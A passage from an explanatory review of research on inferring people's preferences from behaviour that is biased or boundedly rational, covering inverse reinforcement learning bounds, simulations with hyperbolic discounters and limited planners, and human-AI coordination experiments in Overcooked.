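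$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde{\gamma})(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde{\gamma}-\gamma^*|$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward. The bound shrinks to zero as the two discount factors approach each other, which seems to contradict Skalse and Abate. The difference comes from the assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that the data single out one set of parameters, which excludes reward functions like the one with the 900 payment and the 1,000 charge. Skalse and Abate allow all reward functions, and object that the data rarely single out one in real cases. They also criticise Hong and colleagues for using ordinary distance and for not establishing when log-concavity holds.

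The bound can also be very loose. With five actions, a maximum reward of 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, it permits a divergence of 500, which is far too large to guarantee anything useful. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether inference works in such cases.

Hong and colleagues ran several simulations. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person could head for a distant goal of unknown value or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. Lava could trap the person on the way, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. Some simulated people underestimated this risk, and others cared too little about the future. The error in the inferred reward stayed small as long as the behavioural model was nearly right. The same was true in Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad, when the simulated players misjudged the engines' power or were still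 learning to play.

They then collected games from ten people. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off to one side. The learner had to infer the pad's position, and it misinterpreted these crashes when it assumed near-perfect play. Its error fell as the researchers mixed more of the players' real behaviour into its model of them.

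This is encouraging, but it was an easy test. The learner had to find only one number, the horizontal position of the pad. The "real human" behaviour came from a program trained to imitate all ten players together, which left out differences between them. The researchers also improved the learner's model by moving it straight towards the correct answer, which is possible only when the correct answer is known. The experiment shows that small errors in a model need not be disastrous, but it provides little evidence about whether a psychologist's next improvement to a model will help the learner infer what people want more accurately.

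### Why better prediction can mislead

Researchers can't observe what people truly want, so they usually judge a behavioural model by how well it predicts what people do. Steinhardt and Evans argued in 2017 that this can favour the wrong model.

Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the goal but wrongly predicts that the person will rest on two of the days gets only 98 right. A researcher who picks the model with the better score will conclude that the person enjoys boring work. If a shortcut to the goal then appears, the chosen model will predict that the person ignores it.

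The details of the work might still reveal its purpose. A student preparing for an exam reads differently from one reading for fun, so a model that understands the goal should predict these details better. Steinhardt and Evans think this is reasonable but not certain. They point out that linguists expected models built on the tree structure of sentences to predict text best, but models that mostly ignored this structure did better.

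They also simulated a learner watching Alice, who has nine days to complete a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. A fully rational person would do the task on the first day or never. After six days, a learner that assumed rational choice with random errors was almost certain that the task wasn't worth the effort to Alice. When she did it, the learner attributed her earlier delay to random error and returned to roughly its initial estimate. A learner that also considered hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give immediate costs and rewards extra weight, never became confident that the task wasn't worth the effort to her.

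In Alice's case, a better model of behaviour also gives a better account of what she wants. Steinhardt and Evans's example of Bob, a long-term smoker, is harder. Bob would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he denies the health risks or expects to relapse. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour accurately in many situations, including hypothetical ones. Most people would still say that an assistant shouldn't offer him cigarettes at random moments. If the theory that he is addicted makes the same predictions, testing predictions can't show which theory is right. This is a realistic example of Mindermann and Armstrong's problem.

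One possible solution is to give some choices more weight than others. People may choose more in line with their real values when they take time to think, consult experts or try out the alternatives. On that view, a learner needs to predict only what people would choose after enough reflection. But deciding how much reflection is enough also requires a normative assumption, and Steinhardt and Evans say that turning the idea into a safe and practical algorithm remains difficult.

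### People who are still finding out what they like

All of these proofs treat the person's policy as fixed, but people's choices change as they learn. A new subscriber to a film service may watch a western, a comedy and two documentaries before discovering that they prefer thrillers. An AI system that treats every choice as equally informative will misread the early ones.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from such a person. It first assumes only that the person's average regret approaches zero over time. Regret means the enjoyment the person loses by not watching the best genre from the start. For instance, if total regret after $T$ evenings is at most $\sqrt{T}$, it is at most 10 after 100 evenings and 100 after 10,000, so the limit on the average loss per evening falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

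An assistant can match this viewer by recommending whatever the viewer watched last time. If enjoyment is on a scale from 0 to 1, the assistant's total regret is at most 1 more than the viewer's, because it repeats the viewer's choices one evening late. When the best choice depends on the situation, the assistant can repeat the viewer's last choice in the same situation, and its extra regret is at most the number of situations.

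But this doesn't reveal the full reward function. A viewer who watches only thrillers has no regret whether they enjoy only thrillers or enjoy every genre equally. Any estimate must be far from the truth in at least one of these cases, and observing the viewer for longer never reduces that error. The assistant can recommend thrillers, but if the service loses them, the viewing history gives it no basis for choosing a replacement.

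A viewer who keeps making mistakes reveals more. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also considered a viewer who follows the Boltzmann model while gradually learning the true values. Suppose that β is 1 and this viewer ends up watching thrillers 70% of the time, comedies 20% and westerns 10%. Subtracting the logarithms of these shares gives an estimate that thrillers are worth about 1.25 more than comedies, and comedies about 0.69 more than westerns. The researchers proved that, with high probability, such an estimate approaches the true differences as the number of evenings grows, provided that the viewer learns fast enough and no genre becomes too rare.

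That guarantee holds only if the observer knows β and the viewer is a Boltzmann chooser. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the Boltzmann model doesn't capture bounded rationality. They leave open how much more an assistant could learn if it could influence the person's choices as well as watch them.

The assumption of vanishing regret is much weaker, but it still excludes some people. If the habitual commuter doesn't value the view, they lose five minutes on every trip, so their average regret never falls.

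## Simulations in which the true preferences are known

The proofs show how wrong a learner can be, but not how wrong it will usually be about a person with an ordinary flaw in reasoning. To measure that, researchers simulate people whose preferences they already know. They choose a reward function, write a planner with a particular flaw, and show a learner the actions the simulated person takes. Then they compare the reward function the learner infers with the one they chose.

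Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain in *Human irrationality* why real people can't take the place of simulated ones in these experiments. An experimenter can't give a volunteer one bias and no others, and must rely on volunteers' own reports of what they want, which may suffer from the same biases as their behaviour. Researchers developed the simulation method between 2015 and 2021, mostly using mazes of a few hundred squares, where a program can calculate the best plan exactly.

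### A doughnut on the way to lunch

The classic example comes from Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. Their artificial people discount the future hyperbolically. In the simplest version, a reward $r$ that is $d$ minutes away feels as if it were worth

$$\frac{r}{1+d}$$

Take a walker who is three minutes from a doughnut shop and five minutes from a vegetarian café further along the same street. The doughnut is worth 6 to the walker and the meal is worth 10.

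| Position | Doughnut | Meal | Walker prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6/4 = 1.5 | 10/6 = 1.67 | Meal |
| Two minutes later | 6/2 = 3 | 10/4 = 2.5 | Doughnut |

The walker sets out for the meal but stops for the doughnut. Exponential discounting, the standard model, can't produce this reversal, because each minute of delay reduces both values by the same proportion.

Evans and colleagues distinguish two kinds of hyperbolic discounter. A naive one expects to keep its current ranking of the options and so does not avoid temptation, while a sophisticated one foresees that the ranking will change and may plan around it. If a back street leads to the café in five and a half minutes without passing the shop, the meal is worth 10/6.5, or 1.54, at the start. This is more than the doughnut is worth, so the sophisticated walker takes the back street. If the back street takes six minutes,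 the meal is worth only 1.43, and the walker goes straight for the doughnut.

When someone eats a doughnut within sight of a café, a learner without this bias in its model infers that they like doughnuts more. A learner that models the walker as naive can instead infer a range for the meal's value. The walker set out for the meal, so it must be worth more than 1.5 times the doughnut. The walker then stopped at the shop door, where the doughnut was available at once and the meal was still two minutes away, so the meal must be worth less than three times the doughnut. An assistant using the first learner would recommend the doughnut shop, and one using the second would recommend the back street.

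The second learner was also given how steeply the walker discounts. If it has to infer that too, with $1+kd$ in place of $1+d$ and $k$ unknown, the same walk fits any meal worth more than the doughnut. More observations can narrow the range, but Skalse and Abate proved in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) that IRL alone generally can't infer enough about people who discount this way to identify the best policy for them.

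In one of Evans and colleagues' tests, a person eats twice at the doughnut shop and once takes a detour to eat at the café. Their program gave a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café. A program without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the detour as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same three lunches, 54% (± 7 points) judged that the person preferred the café.

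In another experiment, 120 participants who had evidence that the walker preferred the café rated temptation as the best explanation for the walker's choice of a doughnut. Another 71 participants had no such evidence and wrote their own explanations. More often than temptation, they suggested that the walker had a false belief, such as not knowing about a nearer shop, or simply liked the chosen place. The program also ranked these explanations above temptation, which explains the choice only if the two values fall within a narrow range.

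Evans and colleagues had to use human judgements as their standard of correctness, and they called for a better one. Their model also assumes that the values of 10 and 6 are the walker's true preferences and that the ranking at the shop door is a lapse. Many people would agree, but nothing in the data favours the walker's preferences at the start over those at the door.

### Can a learner discover the flaw by itself?

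Evans and colleagues' program could allow for temptation because they had written that bias into it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a program could learn such biases from data. Its simulated people moved through 14-by-14 mazes in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties, and any step could accidentally send them sideways. There were six kinds of simulated people: perfect planners, naive hyperbolic discounters, sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, those who saw only nearby rewards, those who underestimated the chance of an accident, and those who overestimated it. Each kind also had a version with Boltzmann noise.

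The learner modeled a person's planning with a neural network that takes a maze and a reward function and outputs a policy. If the rewards are known, training can adjust the network until its policy matches the person's. Once the network is fixed, the same kind of training can adjust the rewards instead.

The impossibility theorem rules out learning both a person's rewards and their way of planning from behavior alone, because a person who maximizes a reward behaves the same as one who minimizes its negative. Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that a person plans the same way in every maze, plus one of two further assumptions. In one version, the learner knew the true rewards in 7,000 of 8,000 mazes and had to infer the rest. In the other, it knew none of the rewards but assumed that the person was close to optimal, so the network first learned to imitate perfect planners and then adjusted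 from there.

Each learner's score was the share of the best possible true reward that a perfect planner collected when acting on the inferred rewards, averaged over all twelve kinds of person.

| What the learner assumed | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Same planning everywhere, some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Same planning everywhere, person close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% |
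| Optimality | 67.0% |

All four learners used the same kind of network, so the differences in their results come from their assumptions. Learning the flaw gained about 7 to 10 points over assuming Boltzmann rationality.

The network was a handicap because it only approximates planning. When the simulated people planned perfectly, an exact planning program scored 98.1%, while the network that was given some of the rewards scored 86.9%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the flaw, but their detailed results are more mixed. The exact program, which modelled choices as nearly perfect, did better than the networks on all six kinds of simulated person whose choices had no noise. It did worse on most of the noisy kinds and scored below 10% on two of them.

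Shah and colleagues suspect that naive and overconfident people usually still reached the best square, which would explain why a program that assumes perfect behavior coped so well with them. Once a learner has located that square, it can go there and stay. A maze with one best destination is therefore an easy test, because most errors about the other rewards don't affect the score.

Shah and colleagues also checked how well each learner predicted a person's moves after the walls of the maze had changed. The results for people who planned perfectly are striking:

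| Learner | Moves predicted correctly | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| Network with no assumption of near-optimality | 72% | 3% |
| Network that assumes near-optimality | 64% | 89% |
| Exact planning program | 26% | 98% |

The best predictor was almost useless for inferring what the person wanted. The exact program predicted poorly partly because several moves are often equally good. But the first row supports Steinhardt and Evans's warning about choosing a model by its predictions.

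### When mistakes reveal more than good choices

A perfect planner might seem the easiest person to learn from. Chan and colleagues tested this with a wider range of flaws, which they produced by altering the standard calculation of a perfect plan. That calculation gives each situation $s$ the value

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big(r + \gamma V(s')\big)$$

In words, the value of a situation is the immediate reward $r$ plus the discounted value of whatever comes next, averaged over chance outcomes and assuming the person takes the best action $a$. Changing one part of this equation at a time produces a different kind of simulated person.

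| Part changed | Resulting person |
|---|---|
| The maximum | Picks better actions more often, but not always (Boltzmann) |
| The probabilities | Overestimates their own control, or expects things to turn out well or badly |
| The reward | Feels losses and gains unequally |
| The sum | Cares about the best moment, not the total |
| The discounting | Is short-sighted or discounts hyperbolically |

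The simulated people faced 20 randomly generated problems, and the learner had to infer which of 64 reward functions each person had. At first, the learner knew exactly which flaw each person had. Seven of the eight flaws had at least one setting at which the person revealed more about their reward function than a perfect planner did. The exception was unequal feelings about losses and gains.

The walker example shows how this can happen. Suppose the meal is worth 10 and the learner wants to know whether a doughnut is worth 1 or 6. A patient walker eats at the café in both cases, so the learner can't tell which value is correct. A naive hyperbolic walker stops at the shop if the doughnut is worth 6 but walks past if it is worth 1, so the learner can identify the value after observing one lunch.

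Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulator, where a car had to merge into traffic and the driver had one of four sets of preferences. Drivers who planned far ahead merged in much the same way whatever they wanted, and the learner did no better than guessing. Short-sighted drivers who cared enough about speed overtook by going off the road, while the other short-sighted drivers merged. For the most short-sighted drivers, the learner gave the true preferences a typical probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for guessing.

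These comparisons use the most informative setting of each flaw. At many other settings, especially extreme ones, the simulated people revealed less about their preferences than a perfect planner would. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, but that would help only if the robot knew precisely how short-sighted they were.

The damage from wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality was much larger than any difference between one flaw and another. Sometimes the learner assigned the true reward function a lower probability than it had before observing any behaviour. In the doughnut case, it would treat the stop at the shop as evidence that a doughnut is worth more than 10, and would become more confident with each further stop.

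An approximate model of the flaw often prevented most of this harm. In many cases, a learner that modeled the right kind of flaw at the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. The same was true of a learner that assumed steep discounting when the person looked only a few steps ahead.

Wrong assumptions look more harmful here than in the mazes, at least when the simulated people's choices contain no noise. One likely reason is that the studies scored learners differently. Chan and colleagues measured how much probability the learner gave to the exact reward function, whereas Shah and colleagues measured how much reward an assistant could get by acting on the inferred one. A learner can misjudge most of the rewards and still go to the right square. Which measure matters more depends on whether the assistant will face the same choices again or new ones.

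### Options the person never considered

A learner can have a correct model of how a person chooses but be wrong about which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright wrapping catches their eye, without noticing a cheaper packet on the shelf that contains more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two packets will conclude that the shopper likes bright wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

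The size of the error depends on which options the learner wrongly adds or leaves out. For example, a driver who dislikes driving knows only two roads to work, which take 40 and 45 minutes, and chooses the 40-minute road. The learner initially assigns equal probability to the driver liking or disliking driving, with each minute worth 1 or −1 respectively, and assumes the Boltzmann model with β = 0.1.

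| Roads the learner thinks the driver considered | What the learner concludes |
|---|---|
| 40 and 45 minutes (correct) | 1.6 to 1 that the driver dislikes driving |
| 20, 30, 40 and 45 minutes | 3.7 to 1 that the driver likes driving |
| 20, 30 and 40 minutes | 7.4 to 1 that the driver likes driving |

In the last row, the driver picks the option on the learner's list that is worst for someone who dislikes driving, so the learner treats the choice as strong evidence against the driver's true preference.

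Freedman and colleagues found the same pattern with simulated people who chose paths across a grid containing patches of lava. The learner did worst when its list of the person's options wrongly included the best path and omitted some paths the person did consider. Mean regret was 2.06 in those cases, compared with 0.23 when the list included everything the person considered. But each figure comes from only 24 cases, the median regret was zero in both groups, and a few cases with very high regret account for most of the 2.06.

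Some errors cancelled out. If the person would pick the same path from either list, swapping the person's list with the learner's reverses the effect of the error. Freedman and colleagues proved that the average regret in these cases is zero if each pair of lists is as likely as its reverse. They suggest that a learner should err towards a long list of options. That makes the worst case less likely, but it doesn't help the commuter who has never heard that road B opened, because the learner's long list will still include B. They drew most of their lists at random, which they acknowledge is unrealistic, since what people overlook usually has a pattern.

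### People who plan a little and then plan again

The Boltzmann model describes a person who has worked out the value of every action but sometimes fails to choose the best one. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Tan, Mann and colleagues (2020) limit the planning itself. Their simulated person looks ahead until reaching a randomly chosen limit on effort, carries out the most promising partial plan, and then plans again from the resulting state.

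Such a person can fail to reach their goal at all. In one maze, keys open doors and each key works only once. The person uses a key on the first door towards a blue gem without realising that they needed to collect two other keys first, so they can no longer reach the gem. A learner that expects successful plans has trouble inferring that the blue gem was the goal.

Tan and colleagues' learner, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, handles this as follows:

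1. Guess a number of goals, and for each guess simulate a partial plan that a limited planner might make.
2. After each observed step, give less weight to the guesses whose plans don't fit it.
3. Extend a plan only when the person has reached the end of it.
4. If a few guesses come to dominate, copy those and drop the weak ones.

The third step saves much computation because the learner never has to find the best action for every situation and every goal. In the maze with the keys, the learner took less than a second per observed step on average, compared with 154 seconds for Bayesian IRL. The IRL program reached its limit before finishing its calculation, and it identified the right gem a third of the time, the same rate as guessing among three gems.

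The difference in that comparison had more to do with computing than with psychology. When the researchers gave the IRL program the observed paths in advance, so that it could focus on the relevant situations, it named the right gem 80% of the time by three-quarters of the way through, slightly better than the new method's 74%. But the new method resembled human observers more closely. Over ten paths, its judgements correlated at 0.89 with the average judgements of eight people, compared with 0.51 for IRL. For example, when the person in the maze turned back for a second key, the human observers and the new method switched to the blue gem. IRL stayed with the yellow one because it assumes a Boltzmann person, who may well undo earlier steps by chance.

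The flawed paths in the accuracy tests came from the same planning model that the learner assumed, which made the task easier. Tan and colleagues also tested the learner on paths that did not match its assumptions. In a task of stacking lettered blocks into words, accuracy fell from 87% to 43% when the artificial person used a cruder method to judge how close they were to finishing. Accuracy was 73% on paths from five real people. In the maze with the keys, the learner was no less accurate with real people than with artificial ones.

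### Simplified pictures of the task

People may also plan well but in a simplified version of the world. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Ho and colleagues (2024) imagine someone who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. In some neighbourhoods the bakery stands in a courtyard that can be reached only through an unlocked building. A person who treats all buildings as obstacles will go to the restaurant.

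The simulations placed this person in three mazes. In one, the person could reach the bakery by the street and went there. In the other two, the person went to the restaurant. A learner that considered only rewards inferred with high confidence that the person preferred fast food, because the restaurant had two visits and the bakery had one.

A second learner considered preferences and simplifications together, and concluded that the person preferred the bakery and didn't notice the unlocked buildings. Only such a person would have made all three trips. Someone who preferred fast food would have gone to the restaurant in the first maze too, and someone who preferred the bakery and knew about the unlocked buildings would have cut through them in the other two.

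Of 100 people who watched the same trips, 70% also inferred a preference for the bakery. The second learner's judgements correlated with people's at 0.97, compared with 0.76 for the first learner's, but these figures come from only four scenarios.

Rane and colleagues also give a formula for how much a learner can lose by ignoring the simplification:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\gamma\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_{s,a}\big\|T(\cdot \mid s,a)-\tilde{T}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big\|_1$$

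Here $T$ gives the true probabilities of what each action leads to, $\tilde{T}$ gives the ones the person plans with, and γ is the discount factor. If the person mistakes an open door for a wall, the last term is 2, its maximum. With γ at 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the formula then allows a loss of up to 180, even though the worst policy can be at most 20 worse than the best. A designer can use the formula to check that small misunderstandings will do little harm, but it doesn't help in the bakery example.

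### What a driver doesn't look at

The most recent of these studies, *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025), reverses the problem by assuming that the learner knows what a driver wants and has to infer what the driver tends to overlook. For instance, someone who learned to drive in southern California may pay little attention to ice.

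In their model, a driver picks a set of objects $C$ to pay attention to and then plans as if nothing else existed. The probability of picking a set is

$$P(C) \propto e^{V(C)\,-\,|C|\,+\,H(C)}$$

where $V(C)$ is how well the resulting plan works in the real world, $|C|$ is the number of objects, and $H(C)$ is the driver's bias towards or against noticing things of each kind. The first two terms are a version of the resource-rational trade-off, and the third adds a habit of attention that may not suit the situation.

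Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers on small grids with ice, traffic cones and parked cars. The learner recovered the biases about ice and cones well from 125 trips per driver, but had more trouble with parked cars. Hitting a parked car loses 100 points, while the biases ranged from −50 to 50. A driver with a bias of −50 against noticing a parked car still gains about 49 by noticing it, so behaves like a driver with no bias. Hitting a cone loses only 10 points, so the same bias is enough to make the driver ignore the cone.

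They also tested whether ordinary IRL could explain a driver who overlooks ice by assuming the driver enjoys it. Even the best-fitting version behaved differently from the driver. It sometimes failed to reach the destination, and it mostly visited one of the two icy patches, though the driver had crossed both about equally often. However, the researchers gave IRL only two adjustable rewards for ice. A more flexible reward function might have fitted better while being just as wrong about what the driver wanted.

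For a more realistic test, Banerjee and colleagues took ten scenes from recordings of real traffic published by Waymo, a self-driving car company. The surrounding cars followed the paths of real vehicles, but the driver under study was a program that could see only one other vehicle at a time. The learner recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers from about 12 minutes of driving each. Banerjee and colleagues have not yet validated the method on human behaviour, and they leave the harder task of inferring wants and attention together to future work.

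### Flaws that nobody programmed

In most of these studies, the researchers chose both the artificial person's flaw and the range of flaws the learner could consider. Banerjee and colleagues generated their drivers with the same model they then used to interpret them, so the 12 minutes of driving is how much the method needs when its assumptions are exactly right. Shah and colleagues gave their networks no list of biases, but every artificial person had the same flaw in all 8,000 mazes. They acknowledge that real people probably have different biases in different tasks. For example, someone may be patient about saving money but often stay up too late.

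A real person's behaviour may also seem to come from one flaw when it has another cause. If a patient walker is heading for the café but goes into the doughnut shop because it has started to rain, the path is the same as the naive walker's. A learner that models temptation but not rain will infer that this person can't resist doughnuts, and its assistant may start sending them down the back street on dry days. A simulation would reveal this error only if its designers had included rain.

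In a simulation, the researcher also chooses what the person really wants. For a simulated version of Bob the smoker, the researcher would set the value of smoking to a number, and the learner would be right if it recovered that number. A learner that watches a real smoker may also estimate this value, but nobody knows the true value to compare the estimate with.

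## Experiments in which machines learn from or work with real people

Experimenters can't directly observe what people want, but they can pay volunteers to pursue a particular goal for a few minutes. They then know the goal while still observing real human behaviour, including people's habits and mistakes. Several studies since 2019 have used such tasks to compare models of people that a machine might rely on.

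### Making soup together

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two players share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns the team 20 points.

AI systems had beaten human experts at Go and other competitive games after practising against other AI systems. Carroll and colleagues argued that this practice doesn't prepare a system to cooperate. In a competitive game, an opponent's mistake can only help the system. In one of their examples, an agent expects a score of 3 and gets 7 because its opponent chose badly. In the cooperative version, the agent counts on its partner for a score of 8 but gets 1.

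The researchers compared three agents. One practised with copies of itself (self-play), another in a group of three agents that trained together, and the third with an imitation of human players. The researchers built the imitation from half of the roughly 16 games they had recorded between people in each kitchen. Sixty people recruited online then played in five kitchens, each person with only one of the agents. The agent trained with the imitation scored highest in three kitchens and about as well as its best rival in the other two.

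The other agents had learned habits that worked only with their training partners. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used just one and waited for its soup while its human partner filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents trained without human data acted as if everyone would go round in one direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

These agents expected a partner like themselves, which isn't quite the same as expecting an optimal one. Carroll and colleagues also built a planning program that expected near-optimal play, but tested it only with simulated people, in two kitchens. It did badly, largely because it expected its partner to move faster than people do. A planner that used the imitation as its model of people did well only if its simulated partner behaved exactly like the imitation, and otherwise got stuck in loops.

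Human data gave a smaller advantage with real people than with simulated ones, perhaps because people learned to work around the agents' habits. The advantage also depended on which games were analyzed. The researchers left out 41 games, including many in which people made no real attempt to cook. With the uncooperative games included, the lead over self-play was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

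### Partners trained without human data

Carroll and colleagues considered that practising with the imitation may have helped because its erratic behaviour prepared the agent for more situations, whether or not it resembled a person. They thought this unlikely, but Strouse and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, made it more plausible. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, trains an agent with a population of self-play agents and with earlier versions of them, saved before they had finished learning, so the agent practises with both clumsy and skilled partners. With human partners, this agent scored significantly higher than agents trained by self-play or with an imitation of people, and people preferred playing with it.

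If the goal is only to build a good teammate, varied training partners may therefore matter more than an accurate model of people. But Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, point out that training with varied partners gives no explicit model of human behaviour, so it can't predict what a person will do or infer what they want. They add that it is hard to make the partners varied enough to cover real people without making cooperation impossible.

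Later researchers have often tested their agents with simulated people. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025), which varies the kitchens an agent trains in, found that guiding this training by score instead of regret improved teamwork with a simulated human in all five test kitchens. However, *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) had compared such simulations with recordings of real players and found that people did things the simulations did not, so it warned that tests with simulated humans can't fully compare methods. Some recent work includes human experiments, such as *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026).

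### Making the same mistake every day

Laidlaw and Dragan used the Overcooked recordings to study a weakness of the Boltzmann model, which treats every mistake as a separate accident. They describe a person who walks to work by a longer route four days in a row. A Boltzmann learner that knows the person just wants to get to work will still predict the shorter route on the fifth day. Their alternative, the Boltzmann policy distribution, applies the formula to whole policies instead of single actions or trips:

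$$P(\pi) \propto e^{\beta J(\pi)}$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the total discounted reward a person can expect from following policy $\pi$. A person is more likely to have a better policy, but one who has a poor policy keeps following it.

Suppose the learner is given the fact that our commuter doesn't care about scenery, so road A is worth five minutes less than road B. With β at 0.5, the Boltzmann model gives A a probability of 7.6% every morning. In a simple version of the new model, the commuter either usually takes A or usually takes B, with a 5% chance each day of taking the other road. The learner initially assigns a 7.6% probability to "usually A".

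| Trips on A so far | Boltzmann prediction for A | Policy-based prediction for A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 12% |
| 1 | 8% | 60% |
| 2 | 8% | 92% |

In three kitchens, the Boltzmann model was no better than random guessing at predicting real players' next actions. The policy distribution predicted their actions nearly as well as an imitation model trained on other people's games in the same kitchen. It needed only the rules and goal of the game, with no human data beforehand, and it adapted to each player within a game of about three minutes.

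It is less clear whether these predictions improve teamwork. Laidlaw and Dragan tested this only with a simulated human. Agents trained with the policy distribution did better than those trained with the Boltzmann model. But agents that could remember their partner's earlier actions did about as well as agents that couldn't, even though the policy distribution's main advantage is that it learns a partner's habits. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that agents with memory are harder to train.

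They expect the model to improve inference of what people want too, but left that to future work. In the commuter example, suppose the learner has to infer whether the scenery is worth 0 or 10. After five trips on A, the ordinary Boltzmann model gave odds of 268,000 to 1 that the scenery matters. The two-policy version gives odds of about 12 to 1, and they stay the same after 500 trips because a consistent commuter chose the road only once, so all the trips count as a single decision. The learner would still be wrong about a commuter who drives on A out of habit, but other evidence could easily change its conclusion.

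### Inferring how long a person thinks

A person may also keep making the same mistake because they don't think far enough ahead. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, give the example of someone in a maze who walks to an orange star when it is easy to find, but settles for a blue one when finding the orange star takes more searching. If the routes are equally long, the Boltzmann formula can't explain the change, because it depends only on how good each option is, not on how hard it is to find. Someone who prefers orange but looks only a few moves ahead would behave this way. An assistant that accounted for this could point out the way to the orange star.

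Their model gives each person an inference budget, the number of steps of thinking they do before acting. The learner doesn't see the budget, so it averages over the possible values:

$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_b P(b)\,P(a \mid s, R, b)$$

Here $b$ is the budget and $R$ the reward function. The learner adjusts $R$ and the probabilities of the budgets together until the observed actions are as likely as possible. Many planning methods can stop at any point and give their best answer so far, so a single run of 20 steps also provides the answers after 1 to 19 steps. With these methods, the learner avoids the large amount of computation needed to simulate every budget separately.

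Jacob and colleagues tested the model on three tasks. In the maze task, the learner predicted the routes of five artificial agents. The language task used records of 948 games between real people, in which a speaker saw three colours and described one so that a listener could pick it. The learner inferred which colour the speaker meant. Speakers who think about the listener may call a purple patch "blue" if another patch is also purple, and the budget is the number of rounds of such reasoning. In chess, the budget is the amount of search before a move. The researchers estimated separate budgets for each maze agent and for groups of human players or games.

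| Task | Accuracy with inferred budgets | Accuracy of the rival model |
|---|---|---|
| Maze routes (artificial agents) | 44% | 20% |
| Colours, grouped by players' skill | 84.0% | 83.9% |
| Colours, grouped by difficulty | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Chess moves, grouped by players' rating | 44.2% | 43.8% |

The competing model was a Boltzmann model in the first two tasks. In chess, it was a model of how much players rely on their first impression of a move.

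The large improvement came in experiments with artificial agents that behaved exactly as the model assumes. The learner recovered these agents' budgets almost perfectly but still made some errors, which the researchers attributed to mistaken rewards. In the colour game, where the learner had to infer a real person's intention, a model with no reasoning about the listener already scored 83.3%, so there was little room for improvement.

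The inferred budgets seem to measure something about how people think. They were larger for stronger chess players, games against stronger opponents and slower games. In the colour game, the weakest players seemed to use only literal descriptions, while stronger ones sometimes thought about the listener. Such estimates could help an assistant decide when someone needs a hint. But the researchers already knew that the chess players wanted to win, so the chess result doesn't show that modelling thinking time helps a machine infer goals.

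### One number for many kinds of mistake

Building a separate model for every human flaw would take a lot of work. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) asked how far a learner can get with the Boltzmann model if it chooses β carefully. Earlier systems had often set β to 1 or another fixed value. Ghosal and colleagues instead gave people a known goal, collected their feedback and chose the β that made this feedback most probable. They did this separately for each type of feedback, because demonstrating a route may be harder than saying which of two routes is better.

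The researchers found that setting β too high does more harm than setting it too low. Suppose three-quarters of commuters don't care about scenery, and one of these commuters takes road A by mistake. A learner with β at 0.1 still estimates odds of 1.8 to 1 that this commuter doesn't care, and correctly recommends B. A learner with β at 1 estimates odds of 49 to 1 that the commuter loves the view, and wrongly recommends A. If the commuter takes B instead, both learners recommend B, so the higher β does not improve the recommendation. A low β does make learning slower. If a commuter really loves the view, the learner with β at 0.1 needs to observe three trips on A before recommending it, while the learner with β at 1 needs only one.

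Ghosal and colleagues proved that if a person never makes mistakes, the true reward function is among the best explanations of their choices, whatever value of the rationality parameter β the learner assumes. When the person makes a mistake, the probability of that choice under the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. Skalse and Abate's theorem allows for a wrong β but assumes unlimited data, whereas these learners had only five pieces of feedback.

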